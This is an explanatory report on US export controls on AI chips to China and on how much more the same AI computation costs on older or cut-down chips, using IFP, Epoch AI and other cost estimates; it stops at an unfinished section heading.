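# The cost of running AI computations on older chips, and whether it can make export controls effective

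## AI chips, export rules and what counts as an older chip

US export controls bar companies from sending the most capable AI chips to China and a number of other countries without a US government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has issued and revised these rules since October 2022. They are based mainly on performance, so a chip above a set level needs a licence and a chip below it mostly does not. A Chinese company that cannot buy the newest chips can therefore still buy weaker ones, or have them made in China, and connect more of them together. It then pays for more chips, electricity and floor space to do the same work. How much the controls can achieve depends largely on this extra cost.

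### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running it consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. An ordinary processor does a handful of these at once, while an AI chip, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia, does many thousands. A task's compute is the total number of FLOP it needs, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the 2026 dispute over exports, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, or just under two petaFLOP/s. In practice, chips reach only part of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

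A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The FP16, FP8 and FP4 formats use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Fewer bits give more operations per second but larger rounding errors, and each chip has a lowest format in which its circuits can calculate. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the GB300, a server version of Nvidia's B300 chip, at 5 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 15 in FP4. The GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H200 for a developer who trains in FP8. It would be more than seven times as fast for one who could do everything in FP4, because the H200 cannot calculate in FP4 and would have to use FP8. When IFP asked people in the industry in late 2025, none knew of a company that trained large models in a way that used the extra FP4 speed, and most models still used 16-bit formats.

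Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training creates a model by running huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its weights after each batch. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for many examples at once, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast training runs. Inference is running the finished model for users. In the prefill stage, the chip processes the user's whole input together, which also demands mostly arithmetic. In the decode stage, it produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and has to read the weights from memory again at every step. The arithmetic circuits sit partly idle while data arrives, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, limits the speed of this stage. A chip can therefore be good value for inference even if it is poor value for training, as is the case for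 at least one export version of an Nvidia chip.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, though the number no longer matches any particular dimension on the chip. A smaller number means more transistors fit into the same area and each operation uses less energy. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's AI chips, manufactures at 4 nm and 3 nm. Separate US and allied controls on chipmaking machines have limited Chinese factories to roughly 7 nm, and to small volumes.

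### Nvidia's generations

Most comparisons of old and new hardware use Nvidia's data-centre chips, since Nvidia has sold a recognisable series of them for a decade.

| Generation | Chips | Release | Process node | Lowest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | FP16 |
| Volta | V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | FP16 |
| Ampere | A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | FP16 |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | 2022, 2024 | 4 nm | FP8 |
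| Blackwell | B200, B300 | 2024, 2025 | 4 nm | FP4 |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin systems | 2026 | 3 nm | FP4 |

Hopper and Blackwell share a process node. Much of Blackwell's gain per chip comes from its new FP4 circuits and from having two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package where Hopper has one. The H200 has the same die as the H100 and differs only in its memory, which is larger and about 40% faster. The gains from one row of the table to the next are therefore uneven, and a buyer who stays one generation behind may lose a lot or a little, depending on the job.

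A chip remains useful after its successor appears. According to IFP, developers have used recent generations to train frontier models, the most capable of their day, for about four years on average. In December 2025, when Blackwell was already on sale, the older Hopper chips still supplied most of the computing power in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters. IFP expects the useful period to shorten because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year, instead of every two or three years.

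### How the rules draw their line

BIS grades a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, using whichever supported format gives the highest result. The H200's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, and the GB300's is 15,000 × 4, or 60,000. Multiplying by bits stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it does twice as many operations at half the precision. But IFP points out that TPP can mislead when used to compare chip generations. The GB300 has 3.8 times the TPP of the H200, but a developer who works in FP8 gets 2.5 times the speed.

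The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence for chips that met two thresholds: 4,800 TPP, and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) on links to other chips. The A100 and H100 met both. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links but the same processing performance, and sold it to China legally.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route. It removed the link-speed test, so reaching 4,800 TPP was enough to require a licence. It also added a test of performance density (TPP divided by die area) to stop makers from avoiding the controls by selling many small, dense chips instead of one big one. The rule controlled the densest chips from 1,600 TPP upwards and placed lighter controls on less dense ones from 2,400. It took effect on 17 November 2023 and, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products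 and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) noted, kept the previous year's China-wide licensing.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just under the 2,400 threshold. Its peak speed is 296 trillion operations per second in FP8, which gives a TPP of 2,368. That is about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. But its memory is still fast, and IFP judges it highly competitive on price-performance for some inference work. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, and it later approved limited exports. Chinese regulators, who wanted companies to adopt domestic chips, banned purchases of the H20 that autumn.

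The next proposal was the B30A, a Blackwell chip with one die instead of the B300's two and half its memory. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) expected it to have half the B300's performance, still more than 18 times the existing export threshold, at half the price. It calculated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster of equal performance. Two B30As would match one B300 for the same price, so the extra cost would come mainly from additional servers and networking. IFP was arguing against the sale, and a low figure supports its case, but the same reasoning applies to any chip whose price falls in proportion to its performance. The Trump administration refused the B30A in November 2025.

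In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny such licences, but it now reviews applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP with less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The H200, at 15,832 TPP and 4,800 GB/s, is well below both limits. The B30A would have met the bandwidth limit but exceeded the TPP limit, at about 30,000.

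The conditions attached to this policy go well beyond performance:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number of units that customers in the United States have received for use there.
- The exporter must certify that no US order will wait because of the sale, and that production for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.
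- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The testing requirement also has a fiscal purpose. The chips must pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that Washington can collect a 25% tariff, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran, 2026). The tariff affects the chips' price directly, while most other parts of the rules concern their performance or quantity.

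### The rules in December 2026

The January policy concerns chips that physically go to China. A Chinese company could also rent time on newer chips in a data centre abroad, such as in Malaysia. For years BIS had advised that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Owning such chips abroad was already difficult because the licence requirement applies to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the firm operates. BIS confirmed this in guidance that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described in June.

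A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends export controls to the rental market. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Anyone who supplies controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That is roughly 760 H200s, or 200 GB300s. By comparison, xAI's Colossus, one of the largest American clusters, held about 200,000 Hopper chips in June 2025. The limit applies across linked sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can cover chips already in place if their owner later begins to rent them out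 in this way. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-owned users. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 it would not enforce. None of the changes Morrison Foerster lists alters the January policy on H200-class chips. The legal basis for the remote-access control is less certain. BIS had earlier asked Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and WilmerHale reads the rule as expanding the bureau's claimed authority.

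The chips that US rules allow China to buy now differ from those that reach it. BusinessToday's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Washington had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. But Beijing restricts imports of the H200, and on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company no longer ships licensed Hopper products to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the halt is permanent.

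### Three kinds of older chip

In this debate, an "older" chip is any AI chip that does less computation per dollar or per watt than the newest one on sale. A chip can fall short in three distinct ways.

Earlier-generation chips were the best of their day, but newer designs have overtaken them. Examples are the V100, which needs no licence for export to China; the A100, which does; and the H200, which is now two generations behind Vera Rubin. These chips are slower and use more energy per operation than newer ones, but their prices may have fallen, and engineers have had years to write good software for them. The size of their disadvantage depends mostly on their age. IFP estimates that an H200 cluster costs about 50% more than a B300 cluster with the same FP8 training speed, a figure from before the 25% tariff.

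A cut-down export version, such as the H800, H20 or B30A, is a current design that the manufacturer has weakened to satisfy a rule. It uses the same process node as the full chip, so a buyer can learn little from its age. Its value depends on which part the manufacturer weakened and how far the price fell. The H800 lost link speed, which matters for large training runs but much less for small jobs. The H20 lost most of its arithmetic performance but remained a respectable inference chip. The B30A would have had half the full chip's performance in every respect at half the price, so its performance per dollar would have barely changed.

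New Chinese chips made on an older node are a separate case. The main example is Huawei's Ascend 910C, a recent design on 7 nm technology. Its specifications are not far behind those of the Hopper generation. The H200, a Hopper chip, has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth. IFP argues that the gap is wider in practice because Huawei's software malfunctions often and is hard to repair, especially in large clusters. Chinese factories also have to discard far more of what they make. IFP cites estimates that only 5% to 20% of Ascend chips are usable, against a likely 60% to 80% for Blackwell. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart by October 2025 contained dies that Taiwan's TSMC had made before the US government tightened its restrictions. Unlike an Nvidia chip from 2020, Huawei's chips can improve with each new model, but US licence decisions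 cannot make Chinese factories produce more of them.

The January 2026 policy changed both the kind of older chip available to China and its performance. Before the policy, American companies sold China new chips with reduced capabilities. Since then, the US government has been willing to license limited numbers of an intact chip from an earlier generation.

As those limited numbers suggest, export rules can also restrict how many chips a buyer gets. A buyer that can get as many older chips as it likes faces only a larger bill, but a volume cap, a lack of factory capacity or an import ban at home may leave it unable to get enough at any price. The TPP thresholds limit the quality of chips, while the 50% cap limits their quantity. People arguing about whether the controls work often switch between these two kinds of limit.

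Limits on chip quality are hard to judge because ten slow chips can do the work of one fast chip, provided that the network between them is good enough and the buyer can afford all ten. IFP therefore argues that the speed of a single chip has limited strategic relevance, and that performance per dollar across a whole cluster matters more. The relevant measure is then the cost penalty, which is the cost of a fixed amount of compute on the older chip divided by its cost on the newest. A penalty of 1.5 means a bill 50% higher. Since a control on chip quality makes a computation more expensive without forbidding it, judging the control requires knowing how large the penalty is and whether it can ever be large enough.

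## Calculating the cost of the same computation on different chips

An analyst calculates the extra cost of using an older chip by fixing the job and the deadline, counting how many servers of each kind would finish in time, and comparing what each set of servers costs to own and run. A server in these comparisons is one machine with eight AI chips, fast links between them, ordinary processors and memory.

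### The formula

The number of servers follows from the size of the job:

servers needed = compute ÷ (time × utilisation × peak speed per server)

Compute is measured in FLOP, time in seconds and speed in FLOP/s. Suppose a developer wants to do 10^24 FLOP in 30 days on eight-chip H200 servers, each with a peak speed of 16 petaFLOP/s, and expects 40% utilisation. Thirty days is 2.59 million seconds, so each server completes about 1.66×10^22 FLOP, and the job takes 61 servers, or 488 chips. If the developer had 60 days, the job would take about half as many.

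The bill for those servers has four parts:

total cost = servers + network + energy + building

The developer pays for energy as the job runs. Servers, network equipment and buildings last for years, so only part of their price counts toward any one job. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate that part from how fast hardware loses value. They assume chips lose value mainly because newer chips offer more for the same money, and they put the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%. A 90-day job then uses up about 8% of the cluster's initial value. By their estimate, the hardware that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, but the training run used only $40 million of hardware value and electricity.

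The compute and the deadline are the same for both chips, so they cancel out of the cost penalty. Utilisation also cancels out, as long as both chips achieve the same share of their peak speed. The penalty then depends only on the speed, price and power use of each server, and the cost of connecting it to the others.

### IFP's comparison of clusters

IFP applied this method in an appendix to its December 2025 report on Hopper chips. It compared clusters with the same total speed as a cluster of B300s, using these figures for eight-chip servers:

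| Server | Number format | Peak speed (petaFLOP/s) | Rent per hour | Maximum power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | FP8 | 36 | $41.24 | 15.1 |
| B200 | FP8 | 36 | $35.40 | 14.3 |
| H200 | FP8 | 16 | $22.58 | 10.2 |
| A100 | FP16 | 5 | $11.00 | 6.5 |
| V100 | FP16 | 1 | $3.76 | 3.5 |

The rents are median prices from cloud companies, which hire out servers by the hour. IFP uses them as a stand-in for purchase prices, on the assumption that a server that rents for half as much also costs half as much to buy. It then divides the cost of the B300 cluster into 71% for servers, 19% for the network between them and 10% for energy. Buildings are missing from this breakdown. The penalty for any other server is then:

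cost penalty = N × (0.71 × P + 0.19 + 0.10 × E)

N is the number of older servers that match the speed of one B300 server. P is the older server's rent as a fraction of the B300's, and E is its power use as a fraction of the B300's. The 0.19 has no multiplier inside the brackets because IFP assumes that network equipment costs about the same per chip, regardless of the chip's speed.

For the H200, N is 36 ÷ 16, or 2.25. Those 2.25 servers rent for $50.81 an hour, 23% more than one B300 server, and draw 52% more power. The server part of the cost rises from 0.71 to 0.87, the energy part from 0.10 to 0.15, and the network part from 0.19 to 0.43. The total is 1.45, which IFP rounds to "around 50% extra cost", and more than half of the increase comes from the network.

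The same formula reproduces the 20% extra cost that IFP estimated for the B30A. If that chip also draws half the power of a B300, only the network cost grows, and the total is 0.71 + 0.38 + 0.10 = 1.19.

IFP's text gives no penalty for the A100 or V100, and its speed for the A100 needs correcting before it is used in the formula. IFP uses 5 petaFLOP/s in FP16 for an eight-chip A100 server, which NVIDIA's datasheet (2020) lists only "with sparsity". Sparsity is a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero. NVIDIA explains that it doubles the speed when the zeros in a model's weights follow a regular pattern, which they normally do not during training. The server's speed without sparsity, or dense speed, is 2.5 petaFLOP/s. IFP's figures for the other servers are dense speeds. For example, it gives the B300 server 36 petaFLOP/s in FP8, half of the 72 that NVIDIA advertises.

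A real training run supports the lower figure. Cottier and colleagues report that the A100s that trained BLOOM, an open language model, averaged 150 trillion FLOP/s each, or 48% of the 312 trillion dense peak in NVIDIA's datasheet. At 5 petaFLOP/s per server and 40% utilisation, each A100 would have to sustain 250 trillion FLOP/s, or 80% of its dense peak.

With the corrected speed, the parts of each bill are as follows, where the whole bill for the B300 cluster is 1:

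| Chip | Servers to match one B300 server | Server cost | Network cost | Energy cost | Cost penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 2.25 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| A100 | 14.4 | 2.73 | 2.74 | 0.62 | 6.1 |
| V100 | 36 | 2.33 | 6.84 | 0.83 | 10.0 |

IFP's original entry for the A100 would have given a penalty of 3.0. With the corrected entry, V100 servers rent for less than A100 servers for the same amount of computing, although the V100 is three years older. The V100 is more expensive overall only because a V100 cluster has two and a half times as many chips to connect.

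### How the assumptions change the result

The penalty for the H200 is fairly stable under different assumptions, with one exception, but the penalties for the A100 and V100 vary more. Each row below changes the calculation but keeps IFP's rents, power figures and cost shares, except the last row, which ignores the cost shares.

| Assumption | H200 | A100 | V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's method with dense speeds | 1.5 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
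| Network cost follows total speed | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| All chips train in 16-bit formats | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 16-bit formats, and network cost follows total speed | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| The B300 trains entirely in FP4 | 4.4 | 18 | 30 |
| Rent covers the whole bill | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

About two-thirds of the V100's cost penalty comes from the assumption that a slow chip needs as much network equipment as a fast one. The B300 server has eight main network ports, which NVIDIA (2025) rates at up to 800 gigabits per second. IFP in effect assumes that every V100 server has network equipment of similar value, although a V100 server does one thirty-sixth as much work as a B300 server.

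Whether IFP's assumption is reasonable depends on how the developer divides up the training run. If each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on its own examples, all the groups have to exchange a full set of weight updates after every batch. Using slower chips does not reduce that traffic, which supports IFP's assumption. If the developer instead gives each chip a smaller piece of the model, each chip has fewer updates to exchange and can use cheaper links. The opposite extreme is to assume that the network for the whole cluster costs the same whichever chips it contains. That probably understates the cost of using old chips, since a cluster with 36 times as many servers needs more cables and more layers of switches. The V100's penalty in this comparison is therefore between 3.4 and 10, and IFP's figures are not enough to narrow the range further.

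The 19% share for the network is itself an assumption. Cottier and colleagues applied it to the hardware cost of every model they analysed, based on a design for H100 clusters, while an expert they consulted put the share at 10% to 20% for A100 clusters. They estimated the cost of the rest of the server from only three comparisons of server and chip prices. IFP took its cost shares from data on 41 models, the same number that Cottier and colleagues analysed. All of those models dated from before 2024 and were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. On average, 44% of the cost of hardware and energy went on AI chips, 29% on the rest of the server, 17% on the network and 9% on electricity. The B300 cluster is newer, and its costs may divide differently. If the network's share were 10% and the servers' share rose to make up the difference, the penalties would be 1.4 for the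 H200, 5.1 for the A100 and 7.1 for the V100.

IFP compares the B300 and H200 in FP8 with the A100 and V100 in FP16, because the two older chips have no FP8 circuits. That comparison is right for a developer who trains in FP8, but not for one who still uses a 16-bit format. In a 16-bit format, the B300 server's dense speed halves to 18 petaFLOP/s. (The server seller Exxact lists 36, apparently with sparsity.) The H200's speed also halves, so its penalty stays at 1.5, but the A100's falls to 3.0 and the V100's to 5.0. The A100's figure happens to match the one from IFP's uncorrected entry, because halving the B300's speed has the same effect on the ratio as doubling the A100's.

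The H200's penalty is much larger if the B300 can use FP4. A B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so a developer who could do all the arithmetic of training in FP4 would need only a third as many B300s, and the H200's penalty would rise to 4.4. IFP puts the H200 cluster's price-performance at 20% of the B300 cluster's in this case, or a penalty of 5 after rounding. If only half of the operations ran in FP4 and the rest in FP8, the penalty would be about 2.2, because the FP8 half would still take up most of the B300s' time.

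IFP's industry contacts considered it an open question in late 2025 whether anyone could train a large model in pure FP4. Nvidia's researchers had trained a model in the format without much loss of quality, but it had 12 billion weights, which is small by current standards. OpenAI used FP4 in its open model GPT-OSS, but part of the arithmetic needed more bits, so the chips had to run at their FP8 speed. Google and Anthropic relied on non-Nvidia chips, none of which supported 4-bit training. An analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, cited by IFP, found that earlier formats took three to four years to come into wide use. On that schedule, the H200's penalty would rise gradually towards 4 or 5 as developers learn to use FP4.

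A cloud company's hourly rent already covers the network, electricity and building, as well as its profit. IFP treats the ratio of rents as the ratio of server prices alone and then adds network and energy costs, so it may count some costs twice. If rent is treated as the full cost, the cost ratios are 1.2 for the H200, 3.8 for the A100 and 3.3 for the V100. However, rents also depend on how scarce each chip is and how much profit its owner can make on it, so these ratios are imperfect measures of cost.

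Using the B300 as the benchmark because it is newer makes the H200 look slightly better than it would next to the cheapest available option, the B200. The B200 has the same FP8 speed as the B300 and a lower rent. IFP's method gives it a "penalty" of 0.9, meaning that a developer who trains in FP8 would save about 10% by choosing it over the B300. The B300's higher price buys more FP4 speed, which that developer does not use. Measured against the B200, the H200's penalty would be 1.6 instead of 1.5.

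**Utilisation and buildings.** These figures assume that every chip achieves the same share of its peak speed. If a developer reached 40% on H200s, whose software is mature, but only 35% on B300s, the H200's penalty would fall from 1.45 to 1.27. Poor software on the older chip would raise the penalty, which matters more for Huawei's chips than for Nvidia's. The figures also leave out the cost of the building, but this makes little difference by comparison. A data centre's cost depends largely on how much power it has to deliver and remove as heat. The H200, A100 and V100 clusters need 1.5, 6.2 and 8.3 times the B300 cluster's power, and these ratios are close to their penalties. If the building added 15% to the B300 cluster's cost, and proportionally more to clusters that use more power, the H200's penalty would stay at 1.5 and the A100's at 6.1, and the V100's would fall from 10.0 to 9.8.

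### A worked example: the reference run

A training run of 5×10^26 FLOP illustrates how large these clusters would be. To finish in 90 days (7.78 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the run needs a combined peak speed of about 161,000 petaFLOP/s, or roughly 4,500 B300 servers at 36 petaFLOP/s each. The table applies the same steps to the other chips, using dense speeds, maximum server power and IFP's hourly rents.

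| Chip | Servers | Chips | Maximum server power | Rent for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 67 MW | $0.40 billion |
| H200 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 102 MW | $0.49 billion |
| A100 | 64,000 | 514,000 | 418 MW | $1.53 billion |
| V100 | 161,000 | 1,290,000 | 563 MW | $1.31 billion |

Using IFP's original speed for the A100 would halve the figures in that row, to 257,000 chips, 209 MW and $0.76 billion. If the developer had to train in a 16-bit format throughout, the figures in the B300 and H200 rows would double and those in the other two rows would not change.

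The run costs about $90 million more in rent on H200s than on B300s and needs 35 MW more power. A company that can afford the run on B300s can probably afford it on H200s. On A100s or V100s, the rent is more than three times as high, and the cluster draws hundreds of megawatts.

The dollar figures are much less certain than the ratios between them, because an error in the number of chip-hours or in the cloud companies' markup cancels out of a ratio if it affects both chips by the same percentage. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on cloud rents were on average about twice those based on the purchase price of hardware and the electricity it used. A developer who owned the B300s might therefore spend closer to $0.2 billion on the run. Cottier and colleagues considered their ownership-based estimates accurate only to within a factor of three or four. For the language model OPT-175B,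 one of the few with a public cost figure, Meta reported about $2 million, while the rent method gave $1.5 million and the ownership method $0.7 million.

The power column is also a simplification. Cottier and colleagues estimate that chips draw about 75% of their rated power during training, and that cooling and power distribution add 10% to 25%. These adjustments nearly cancel out in the electricity bill, but a site must still be able to supply the chips' full rated power plus the power for cooling and distribution.

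Three things are missing from the table, and all of them count against the oldest chips.

- **Extra network cost.** The rents are for separate servers, and a rented server normally comes with the networking of an ordinary data centre. Hundreds of thousands of chips working on one model need far more. Industry experts told IFP that networks may start to slow down the largest training clusters at well over 100,000 chips. The B300 and H200 clusters would be below that size, while the A100 and V100 clusters would be several times above it.
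- **Failures.** BLOOM's developers trained on 384 A100s and lost one or two chips a week. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 514,000 A100s would have a failure every four to eight minutes, compared with one every hour or two among 36,000 B300s. Unless engineers design the run to continue without the failed chip, each failure stops the work until they replace it and restart from a saved copy of the model.
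- **Whether the chips exist.** IFP estimates that data centres worldwide had installed about 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s by the end of 2025, so 80,000 would be just over 2% of the total. It gives no such count for A100s or V100s. A buyer looking for half a million A100s would depend largely on second-hand dealers and data centres that are closing down, and the attempt to buy so many would itself push up the price.

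The formula does not account for chip availability, so it gives a price for 1.29 million V100s whether or not anyone could obtain that many.

### A smaller run in Brazil and Mexico

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz et al., 2025) provides a separate, rough check on the cost of using A100s. It examines whether Brazil or Mexico could afford to train a useful language model of its own, based on a run of 3×10^24 FLOP. That is about the size of the run behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and less than one hundredth of the reference run. Assuming 55% utilisation and charging the full purchase price of the hardware to this one run, training over 90 or 150 days would cost $8–14 million on H100s and $19–32 million on A100s.

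At either length, the same computation costs 2.3 times as much on A100s as on H100s. This ratio comes almost entirely from the chips' speeds and prices. An H100 running in FP8 is 6.4 times as fast as an A100 running in FP16. Malagon and colleagues price an A100 at $12,000 and an H100 at $33,000, so an A100 costs 36% as much. Multiplying 6.4 by 0.36 gives 2.3. They add 30% to both prices for the rest of the hardware, which doesn't change the ratio.

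IFP's figures allow the same comparison, because the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. With the A100's speed corrected, a computation costs 3.1 times as much on A100s as on H200s in rent alone, and 4.2 times as much once the network and energy are included. Both sources use a Hopper chip that is 6.4 times as fast as the A100. Their results differ because an A100 rents for 49% as much as an H200 in IFP's figures but costs only 36% as much as an H100 in those of Malagon and colleagues, and because IFP charges for the network by the chip. IFP's uncorrected A100 speed would give a ratio of 2.1, close to the result of Malagon and colleagues, but only because that speed is twice the correct one, which offsets the other differences. Together, the two sources suggest that a computation costs two to four times as much on A100s as on Hopper chips.

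The study's conclusion also depends on how purchase costs are counted. Extending the run from 90 to 150 days cuts the total cost by 40% for both chips, since a slower run needs fewer of them. A government that must buy the chips outright and has no other use for them would save that money, but a company that keeps its chips busy for years would save little, because the run uses the same number of chip-hours either way. A one-off buyer can therefore offset the higher cost of using older chips by accepting a longer run. A100s over 150 days cost 1.4 times as much as H100s over 90 days, and the costs would be equal if the A100 run lasted about 210 days.

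Electricity is about 1% of the study's totals, compared with IFP's 10%, but the two figures are compatible. If the 90-day runs were charged only for the 8% of hardware value that they use up, electricity would be 7% to 12% of the cost. Import duty would matter more to the buyer. The study's formula includes a 16% duty on chips for Brazil and none for Mexico, but its totals for the two countries are nearly identical, so the duty seems to be missing from the Brazilian figures. Including it would add millions of dollars to the A100 bill but leave the ratio between the two chips almost unchanged.

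## What older chips cost to buy or rent

Most of the cost of AI computing is the price of the equipment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, and its running costs, including electricity, at $0.9 billion a year. To combine the two, Epoch AI converts the up-front cost into a yearly charge that repays it with interest over the equipment's life. This charge is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks, and 13% for buildings, which last longer. The data centre then costs about $8.5 billion a year in total, of which servers account for 60% and running costs for about a tenth.

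The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the chips stay in use. The same data centre costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment is used for three years, and about $7 billion if it is used for seven. An old chip usually costs less to buy than a new one, but its electricity use does not fall with its price, so energy makes up a growing share of the total cost as the chip ages.

### How much more each dollar buys

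Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted a constant growth rate to each of their main features. They found that FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years, the release price every 5.03 years and the power draw every 15 years. Speed per dollar grows at the rate of speed minus the rate of price, and speed per watt at the rate of speed minus the rate of power, which gives these doubling times:

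speed per dollar: 1 ÷ (1/1.43 − 1/5.03) = 2.0 years

speed per watt: 1 ÷ (1/1.43 − 1/15) = 1.6 years

Direct estimates in the same study give similar results. FP16 speed per dollar rose by 40.8% a year, so it also doubled every two years. Among the fastest chips of each year, speed per watt doubled every 1.57 years. If chips always sold at their launch price, the capital expense for a computation would be twice as high on a two-year-old chip as on a new one, four times as high on a four-year-old chip, and about 5.5 times as high on a five-year-old chip.

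Memory bandwidth per dollar rose much more slowly, by at most 7.8% a year, so a five-year-old chip at its launch price would cost less than 50% more than a new one for the same bandwidth. Age is a much smaller handicap for work limited by memory bandwidth, such as the decode stage of inference, than for training.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also estimated how far export rules hold buyers back by dividing the TPP of the B300, which they put at 56,000, by that of the best Nvidia chip the rules allowed. When that chip was the H20, the ratio was 23.6. The decision to allow the H200, still new when they wrote, would reduce it to 3.54. The estimate assumes that the controls work and that no company outside their reach sells a comparable chip. It also compares single chips at peak speed and counts the B300's full FP4 performance.

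The gap is much smaller per dollar. By the same study's figures, the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. For a developer who trains in FP8, the ratios are about 3.3 and 1.7. The 1.7 ratio for the H200 is close to the penalty of 1.5 that IFP's method gives for that chip.

In a separate series on price-performance, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. The growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues report would give only about 22 times over the same nine years. Most of the difference comes from the number formats. Epoch AI measures performance by TPP, which uses each chip's best format, while Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP16 throughout. Without the GB300's extra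 FP4 speed, Epoch AI's figure would be about 25. Epoch AI's figure is also higher because it adjusts for inflation and Del Sozzo and colleagues do not.

Epoch AI also calculates how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, across 24 chips from several makers. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, with a likely range of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A buyer who cannot get the newest generation therefore falls behind most when other buyers switch to it.

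Two earlier Epoch AI studies gave lower estimates. They found that FP16 speed per dollar rose by 30% a year, which would make a five-year-old chip at its launch price 3.7 times as expensive per computation as a new one. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the 170 devices in those studies, many of which AI developers seldom use, and partly to the fact that the studies treated ordinary arithmetic circuits separately from the specialised ones that AI relies on.

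Epoch AI's purchase prices can be used to calculate a penalty for the chip alone, excluding the rest of the server, the network and electricity. The table shows the cost of a computation relative to the GB300, which is set at 1.

| Chip | Each chip's best format | FP8, or FP16 on the A100 | 16-bit formats only |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| A100 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| H20 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

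The A100's price is from 2023, when Epoch AI last recorded sales. The H20 does the least arithmetic per dollar, even though it is newer than the A100, because Nvidia cut the H20's speed by much more than its price.

Custom chips can be better value than any of Nvidia's. Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much TPP per dollar as the H100. However, Epoch AI counts only what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the chip, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

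All these ratios depend on uncertain prices. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their chips out of the per-dollar analysis because they could not find reliable prices for them.

### Why launch prices overstate the penalty

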